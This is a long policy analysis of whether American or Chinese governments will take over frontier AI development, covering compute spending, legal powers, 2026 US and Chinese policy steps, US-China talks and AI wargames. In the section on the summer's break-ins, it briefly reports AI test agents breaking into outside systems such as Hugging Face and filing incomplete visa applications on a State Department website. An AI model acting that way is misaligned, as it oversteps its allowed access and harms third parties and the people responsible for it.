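Astra's training run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). OpenAI's chip count implies roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundredth of the national run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips but gave no date. A government that took over the industry's chips in late 2026 would still have to scale up a hundredfold from Astra in about a year. Scaling up fivefold at a time would require three runs, which would take ten months at 100 days each, without pauses to study the results.

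### Private spending against the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Apollo cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, the same peak share as the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Berg and Ho's 0.8% is higher because it covers all of NASA. NASA spent $3.0 billion of its $4.5 billion on Apollo in 1966, which suggests that its total share of GDP was closer to 0.6%.

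In April 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Comparing this with the older programmes requires dividing it by American output in 2026. The official total is not available yet, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis was still revising the third quarter in late November. A reasonable estimate is $32.5 trillion, based on the $30.5 trillion implied by Berg and Ho's percentages plus about 6.5% for growth and inflation.

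| Spending | Share of GDP in the year shown | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1946 | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| Apollo, 1966 | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| NASA at its peak, on Berg and Ho's figure | 0.8% | $260 billion |
| Four companies' planned investment, 2026 | 2.2% | $725 billion |

The four companies therefore planned to invest a share of GDP between five and six times as large as either programme's at its peak. If GDP turns out to be a trillion dollars higher or lower, their share will still be between 2.1% and 2.4%.

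Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and not all of it is spent in the United States. Companies don't consistently report their AI spending separately, as Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) points out, although executives say that AI drives most of their data-centre spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American companies commonly build data centres abroad, and that many of their chips are used to choose advertisements or serve cloud customers. But only 18% of the money would have to go to AI in the United States to match Apollo's share of GDP, and 36% to match Berg and Ho's figure for NASA.

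Measuring by share of GDP also makes the old programmes look as large as possible. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* adjusts only for inflation and puts Apollo's peak at roughly $42 billion a year, a third of the figure in the table. Share of GDP better measures how much a country is willing to give up, while the inflation-adjusted figure is closer to what the money could buy. The companies' plans are far larger on either measure.

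### What a government could still add

An Apollo-sized sum of $130 billion would raise the four companies' investment by only 18% if the government spread it across the industry. It would matter much more to a single developer. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a project with that sum and an extra $130 billion would have 3.6 times OpenAI's computing budget.

Government money would also matter more if investors became less willing to fund AI. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI argues that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, investment would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold a year. It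 doubts this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A government could borrow to keep investing for a while after private lenders stopped, but it would eventually face the same limit.

Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* describes shortages of memory chips, fibre-optic cable, power, water and land, which money can't immediately relieve. A government could offer federal land, approve power lines faster and use its legal powers to move the project's orders to the front of the queue. Permits and land may well be its most useful contribution, because large power plants can take much longer to build than data centres. Berg and Ho cite an earlier finding that power plants of more than 3 GW take around five years to build, while xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. Moving the project up the queue for scarce memory chips, however,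 would only take them from other buyers. The government could also help with security, though strong security would slow the work.

A national project could pool computing power from several developers, which no company could do by itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest American developers was using in December 2025, measured in H100s.

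| Developer | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, so pooling would add the equivalent of about 11 months of growth. This is close to Berg and Ho's estimate that consolidation alone would bring larger runs forward by about a year.

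### Would merging the labs speed them up?

The gain from pooling could be larger than 11 months. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and a project that stopped selling its models could use those chips for research. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. Rival labs presumably repeat many of one another's experiments because they keep results secret. A merged project could run each experiment once and use the best methods in everything it trained.

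But the five companies' chips, together equivalent to 6.1 million H100s, would be hard to use as a single machine. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google designs its own, and OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia's. Engineers adapt their training software to particular chips, so a merged project would have to rewrite a lot of it or train its largest model on only some of the hardware. It would also have to choose among five sets of methods, and some of the people whose work it dropped might leave.

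No government has merged several frontier labs, so the delay a merger would cause is hard to estimate. If it held up research for six months, a project that had gained 11 months from pooling would keep only five, and a year's delay would leave the project behind where OpenAI would have been on its own. More chips wouldn't necessarily help it recover, because some work has to be done in sequence. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. A merger therefore looks more useful if the labs already know how to build the next model and lack only the chips than if they are still looking for the right method.

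The project would also need a clear purpose. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that the American government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the energy programmes cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion, but most observers consider them less successful. They had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and they had to produce technology that private customers would buy. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal, and the government was the customer. A merged AI project that kept selling the labs' products would have some of the energy programmes' difficulties. A project that worked only for the government could have a single goal, but taxpayers would have to replace the income from sales, which at Anthropic alone had reached a rate of $30 billion a year by the end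 of March 2026.

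## What the American and Chinese governments have done

By November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had merged its leading AI companies into a national project. Both governments had taken smaller steps, though, and their reasons for each one help to show whether rivalry is pushing them towards state projects. The main American steps were these:

| Date | Step | Main prompt | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
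| November 2024 | Commission calls for a national AGI programme | Rivalry with China | Advice to Congress |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Rivalry and faster science | Directs the Energy Department |
| February 2026 | Pentagon acts against Anthropic | Dispute over military use | Exclusion from government work, partly blocked in court |
| June 2026 | Executive order on frontier models | Dangerous cyber capability | Voluntary for companies |
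| September 2026 | White House accord | Probably the summer's AI break-ins | Voluntary |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | The break-ins and rivalry | Advice to the president |
| November 2026 | Tighter rules on AI chips | Rivalry | Binding |

### A call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. In November 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and made this the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The proposal was closer to the Apollo program than to the Manhattan Project, since companies would do the work under long contracts and the Pentagon would put their equipment orders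 ahead of other customers'.

The commission's evidence for a race was thin. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report did not show that Beijing had such a programme. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government. That gave him an interest in the claim, similar to the Air Force's interest in the missile gap, though it doesn't make him wrong.

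In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, but did not create the programme.

The commission's public priorities have since changed. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists the commission's main proposals from November 2025. The first was a single agency for export controls and sanctions, and another was a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030. The public list did not include an AGI project. One of the ten proposals was classified and concerned the technology race with China, including AI, so the commission may have repeated its earlier idea there.

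The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI from chips to model weights. None of its ten chapters is about an American AGI programme. The commission could still favour such a programme without giving it a chapter, but its recent work on AI has mostly covered what China is doing and how to keep advanced chips away from it.

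### Genesis and the dispute with Anthropic

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use those models in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have agreed to take part.

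Genesis is a state AI project in that the government owns the platform and chooses the research. The Department of Energy uses the companies' general models and adds its own data and machines. It doesn't try to build AGI or take over anyone who does. Genesis would fit Aschenbrenner's forecast of "some form" of government project only on the loosest reading.

The US government came closest to coercing a frontier developer in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its own suppliers. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its model Claude on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February. Officials reportedly threatened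 to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

After Anthropic refused to change its terms, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation before hearing the case.

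In this dispute, the Pentagon wanted to decide how to use a product it had bought. China and the theft of secrets had little to do with it. Officials could hardly have given up Claude over contract terms if they had believed it was a decisive weapon. They behaved as a large customer does, and could give it up because other companies sold something similar. The threat of compulsion still matters as a precedent, since a later government with only one suitable supplier might carry it out.

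### A model that was good at hacking

The government soon needed Anthropic again. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up its work on AI policy. Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that month, and officials pressed to give federal agencies more access to the model so the agencies could look for flaws in their own networks.

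Trump signed the resulting executive order on 2 June. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to such models before release.

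An earlier draft of Trump's executive order on AI asked for access up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says the signed order set the period at 30 days, and that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it would make American AI less competitive. The order itself, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

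A dangerous capability prompted the order, and concern about competition weakened it. Thirty days of access could help agencies repair some of the flaws that a new model finds, but a developer can decline to take part. The arrangement also starts too late for some dangers, because a company may use a model internally for months before it plans a release, and several models caused trouble during internal use in the summer of 2026.

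### After the summer's break-ins

By the end of August, the public knew that OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models had gotten into outside systems in three incidents. The New York Times uncovered another case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026).

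In late September Trump met AI executives and House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but no law enforces them. The timing suggests that the break-ins prompted the accord, although Amodei and other executives had also publicly called for the industry to slow down.

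Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said in the announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, that the group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is a committee with 120 days to write a report, although its name and the choice of an intelligence chief make it sound like the start of a state project. The report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

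The group's instructions make a takeover look unlikely. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that the group will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk and look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do. However, the president can extend the group's work or hand its functions to an agency, so it could become more permanent.

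Clayton has given two reasons for the group's work. On rivalry, he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". On the break-ins, he said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that companies are responsible when their products hack into websites. His group is considering whether companies should have to report such incidents. A reporting requirement would be ordinary regulation, and the companies would still decide what to build.

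These events resembled one of the shocks that Aschenbrenner thought might trigger a government takeover, in which an AI hacked critical systems by itself. Within a few months, the government had obtained a set of promises and appointed a committee. This is evidence against his forecast, but it is not very strong, because nobody died and the victims recovered. He could reasonably say that the real shock has not happened yet. His timetable also allows for this, since it has the project under way by 2028 at the latest.

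### What the law allows

The president has considerable power over AI companies, but no existing law clearly lets him merge them.

The Defense Production Act gives the president the most direct power. Under its first title, he can require a company to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before its other orders. A government could use this to put a chosen AI developer first in line for chips, power equipment or cloud computing. The act also allows loans and purchases to expand production, and lets officials demand information about an industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he made developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the computing used for GPT-4. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another part of the act protects companies from antitrust claims if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement,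 so it could help rival labs work together voluntarily.

The act does not let the president take ownership of a company. No court has decided whether he could use it to make a developer retrain a model or drop its limits on use, as the Pentagon reportedly threatened. The government could argue that it was only asking for a product the company already sold. The company could answer that a model without the limits was a different product, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

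In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. He had taken over most of them to prevent a strike during the Korean War. President Wilson had such authority when he took over the railways in 1917, because Congress had passed a law in 1916 allowing it in wartime. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which for the largest AI companies would mean hundreds of billions of dollars.

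The American government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A training method that a private lab invents with its own money is therefore a trade secret that the lab may publish. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who discovers it, but no equivalent law covers AI. To guard algorithmic insights in the same way, the government would have to bring the research under contract or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

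Export controls give the American government more power over private companies. The Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The department has been much more willing to restrict chip exports.

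Congress could fill these gaps. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, the same day as Trump's order, begins with rules for frontier AI. Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan a Democrat, so the idea has some support in both parties, but the draft has no legal force.

### The forecast of soft nationalisation

In August 2024 two researchers at Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, published an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast. They thought a single government project was legally, politically and practically unlikely, because the AI industry was too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. They expected the government to add powers over the industry one at a time as its security concerns grew, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalisation. Katzke later co-wrote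 *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against a race.

Their forecast has done better than Aschenbrenner's so far, but events have not followed it closely.

| Form of control | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government purchases | Widespread, with one major dispute over terms |
| Tests before release | Voluntary, for models with dangerous cyber abilities |
| Reports of incidents | Under review, with a mandatory system possible |
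| Outside audits | Promised in the September accord |
| Export controls | Binding on advanced chips |
| Government shares in AI companies | Under discussion |
| One merged project | None |

Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted that the government would use many separate powers and that national security would be a common reason. They were less accurate about the direction, because American control has not grown steadily. Trump cancelled both Biden's reporting requirement and the rule on model weights, and his election changed the government's role more than any event in China did. In 2024 developers had to tell the government about their largest training runs, but by late 2026 the nearest replacement for that requirement was an invitation to cooperate.

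The idea of government shares in AI companies also has a different origin from the one either forecast assumed. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses such stakes mainly as a way to share the wealth that AI may create. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which provides a recent model. If the government someday owned part of OpenAI, people would probably describe it as the start of a national project, though the purpose might be closer to earning returns for the public.

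### Whether competition protects companies from control

Competition may make governments reluctant to control AI companies. A government that fears falling behind a rival can take control of its AI companies or remove obstacles for them. Aschenbrenner expects governments to take control, but most of what the American government has done since January 2025 looks like removing obstacles.

Trump has made this reasoning explicit. After China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials also gave competitiveness or innovation as a reason for less control when the government withdrew the draft of the June order and cancelled the rule on weights.

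But officials' stated reasons are not always their real ones. An administration that dislikes regulation would probably have avoided it anyway, and citing China gives it an argument that opponents find hard to answer. AI companies have also lobbied against rules and have the same incentive to cite China. Separating the effect of rivalry from that of ideology would require seeing how a government more favourable to regulation behaved under similar pressure. Biden's administration is a partial example. It saw China as a serious competitor and still required developers to report their training runs, although it did not try to direct their research.

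Rivalry has also led to some strict controls. The United States limits which chips Nvidia may sell to China, which costs the company money. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access further, including access to chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the rule followed criticism by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and members of Congress. It also came soon after reports that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese agent. China calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been harmed. Suspicion of a Chinese spy was another of Aschenbrenner's possible triggers, but here the government restricted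 exports and left the company in private hands.

So far, rivalry has made the American government stricter about what goes to China and more lenient with companies at home. That could change if the American lead shrank. Aschenbrenner would expect a frightened government to take over frontier AI development, while the opposite view implies that it would remove the few rules that remain. American officials still believe they are comfortably ahead, so neither prediction has been tested.

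### What Beijing pays for and restricts

China's government is more deeply involved in its AI industry than the American government is in its own. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public, and officials mainly check that the answers are politically acceptable. State investors hold small "golden shares" in units of Alibaba and Tencent. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work, so a company would find it hard to refuse a request like the one Anthropic refused. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *All Announcements* notes the launch in late 2026 of National Data Group, a state-owned company intended to support the data market.

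But even China's one-party state, which tightly controls information, has moderated its rules to help its companies compete. It had some of the same worries as Washington about slowing them down. The first draft of the 2023 regulations would have held developers responsible for making all AI output true and accurate. The final version required developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that did not reach the public.

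The Chinese state has put more money into chips than into frontier models. In 2024 it set up a third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), to be spent over several years. The AI fund is far smaller than what large companies plan to invest. Alibaba alone said it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, and four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. The national funds understate the state's contribution, because cities and provinces also subsidize computing and electricity in amounts that are hard to total, but the funds are still far below what a Chinese Manhattan Project would cost.

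The commission's 2026 report says that the Chinese military is actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News. Chinese researchers with military links have also adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for intelligence work. Military researchers can therefore use what companies publish, including American companies, but this is not evidence that the military directs any Chinese developer. The Pentagon buys models from most of the leading American labs, yet few people would call those labs military projects.

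The strongest evidence against a secret national project in China is that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission. If the Chinese government saw these weights as its most valuable military secret, it would not let companies post them on Hugging Face, an American website. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest such group on the site. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users.

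Beijing has been more protective of the people who work on AI. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures resemble the travel limits that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for protecting algorithmic insights, and they can be useful even when a company publishes its weights.

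China may next restrict exports of frontier AI models. In November 2026 the commission's bulletin described proposed rules to do so and called them a new tool in the technology competition with the United States. The rules' importance depends on whether publishing weights online counts as an export. If it does, the best Chinese models could become closed, reversing a policy that has won China many foreign users. If the rules cover only sales and transfers to particular customers, they may be mostly a bargaining chip, like China's controls on rare earths. In either case, China would be claiming a power over model weights that the United States adopted in January 2025 and gave up four months later.

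### Two readings of China's aims

Many China specialists think Beijing is trying to spread AI through its economy rather than reach AGI first. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use and are developing everything from chips to applications for that purpose.

China's published plans mostly support him. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but measured success largely by the size of the industry and the spread of its products. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, the Communist Party's Central Committee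 called for China to take the lead in applying AI in industry. Chessen and Martell expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most, so they would consider this a sensible way to compete.

Other documents fit the view that the Chinese government is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the choice matters because the second could describe any modern chatbot. A month later, the city of Beijing used the same phrase in a list of measures that included computing power, data and research on large models. Most of these measures would help an ordinary AI industry, so the list does not show which translation is right.

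At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for China to master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted applications to guide AI development. People quote the first request as evidence of a race and the second as evidence against one. Both requests are consistent with a government that wants a complete AI industry no foreign power can cut off. Such an industry would be useful for AGI but is also worth having without it.

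Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of developing superintelligence. If companies race and the state supplies them with electricity, capital and protection, China could reach AGI without its leaders deciding to pursue it. The same is true of the United States, where private companies are in the lead and the president says he wants America to come first.

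Chip purchases are better evidence of a government's expectations than most speeches. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying on 20 November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would presumably want every good chip it could get. China's preference for slower domestic chips now, in exchange for independence later, suggests that it has a longer timetable in mind. Chinese companies did rent better chips abroad, including in Malaysia, so they may be in more of a hurry than the state.

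None of this rules out a secret programme. China may also emphasise applications because it lacks the chips to do anything else, in which case its policy could change once it had them. But the American agencies overestimated the number of Soviet missiles because they assumed that concealment explained the missing evidence, and it would be easy to repeat that mistake here. Better evidence of a race to AGI would be Beijing taking chips away from several companies and giving them to one, ordering that company to stop publishing, or moving its researchers to a closed site. According to public reports, the government still spreads its chips across many competing developers. On present evidence, China is racing to match American AI and to stop depending on American suppliers. Its leaders are less likely to have committed themselves to reaching AGI first.

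### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China lags differ partly because they measure different things. The gap in chips is wide. According to UA.News, the commission believes that Huawei and Cambricon, the main Chinese designers, remain behind Nvidia and AMD, and that China still has trouble making advanced processors, memory chips and the machines that produce them. Nvidia's software, which most AI engineers know how to use, is another obstacle. Bessent, who also has a policy to defend, thinks China is "probably many years behind".

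The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. Analysts usually measure the gap as the time between the best Chinese model and the first American model that did equally well on the same tests. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 and found an average lag of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In September a Z.AI model matched the cyberattack skills of an American model from five months earlier. That month Trump claimed, without giving a source, that the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

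Trump may have been counting models that American companies use internally but have not released, which would add several months to the lead. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but so far they have had more reason to release them quickly. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, because a model trained on similar questions, or on another model's answers, can score better than it performs in real work.

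China is far behind in chips but only slightly behind in models, which suggests that its developers have been efficient, that copying has helped them, or both. The lag in models could grow if progress comes to depend more on computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against assuming that it will, and criticises American strategists for fixating on the sources of today's lead while ignoring how China might use its own strengths as the technology changes. China builds power plants quickly and has a vast manufacturing sector where it can use AI, and both would matter more if the contest lasted decades.

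The size of the lead matters a great deal to Aschenbrenner's argument. With a lead of seven months, his six-month pause for safety work would leave the United States one month ahead, and few governments would agree to pause on those terms. Better security might have made the lead longer, but China has done much of its catching up through published research, open competition and models on public sale. A state project would have prevented that only if it had also stopped Americans from publishing and selling.

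### Talks between the rivals

While they compete, the two governments have started to discuss the dangers of AI again, as they did briefly in 2024. Officials met in Geneva that May to talk about them, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed in earnest in 2026. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation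 and competition* (2026). He said the purpose was to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

An incident channel would be useful in the kind of case that occurred over the summer. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick, believable message that it was an accident could prevent retaliation. The channel would help less if the sender could not prove its innocence, because a state that had launched an attack would send the same message.

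Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese government also said that the two sides would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither side announced that the incident channel had begun operating.

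The agreement extends the 2024 nuclear understanding to other military uses, which is progress on paper. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how much a person must do to be "involved", and neither can inspect the other's command systems. The agreement also does not limit how capable an AI either country may build. Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

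Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic if he meant that rivals in an AI race would not negotiate, since Trump and Xi had met three times by late November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. He has a stronger case if he meant that they would not agree to limit development. In September Trump said of sharing AI with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control when it had a monopoly, and Kennedy offered to share the Moon landing when he thought the United States was catching up. Trump has a smaller lead than Truman had and has made no comparable offer. The Chinese commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate for the new chip rules, and the trade truce expires in January 2027.

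## Wargames and written scenarios

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival's crash programme to build AGI, or to the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Researchers study such decisions through wargames, in which people play the leaders, and through written scenarios, which work out one possible course of events in detail. In a wargame, unlike in the formal race models, companies and governments can be separate players who misread intelligence, deceive each other and try moves the designers didn't anticipate.

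Neither method produces probabilities. If a wargame's designer decides that each attempt to steal a model works half the time, and players usually try twice, theft will succeed in about three-quarters of the games. Playing more games will only reproduce the designer's guess. The players' choices and arguments are more informative, although people may take risks in a game that they would not take in office.

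At a three-hour workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11 to 61%. That range is too wide to settle whether Aschenbrenner is right.

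### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is probably the longest-running game about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments and AI companies, choosing what to research and which policies to adopt, and the facilitators decide the outcomes. Under the rules, players can develop transformative AI, so the game provides little evidence about a world in which it is decades away.

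The paper reports nationalisation, theft, cooperation and broken agreements during play, but it describes their frequency in words instead of numbers and does not tally how the games ended. Readers therefore cannot work out how often players in the 43 games took over companies or caused a disaster. Even a full count would mostly reflect the particular players and rules involved.

The patterns are still useful. Players made international agreements but found them hard to keep, and weak cybersecurity could change who was ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation. They also stress how hard it is to reconcile a company's interests with its government's.

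The evidence comes from the facilitators' experience, and some of them also designed the game. They may remember the dramatic games best, or notice the behaviour they expected to see. Many players also came from circles already concerned about AI risk. These players might work harder for an agreement than real ministers would, or might race because they had read that states will race.

### RAND's crisis exercises

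*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs its "Day After AGI" games. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, usually playing the president's most senior security advisers. An expert briefs them, they discuss what to recommend, and then the crisis changes, normally for the worse. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about, what information they wanted and what they wished the government had prepared.

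The scenario closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The sum is about 25 times the size of the national AI fund China set up in 2025. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

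Players often wanted to invest capital, relax energy regulations and give labs access to sensitive or classified data. With these measures, the state would move much closer to the companies without taking them over. But the result is only weak evidence against a takeover, because the company in the scenario had asked for help, so the players had no need to force it to do anything.

More importantly, the recommendations depended heavily on the players' beliefs about AGI. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players had received the same briefing, so the facts about China alone did not determine the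 response. This fits the formal models, in which a small change in what a state fears can make racing or restraint the better choice.

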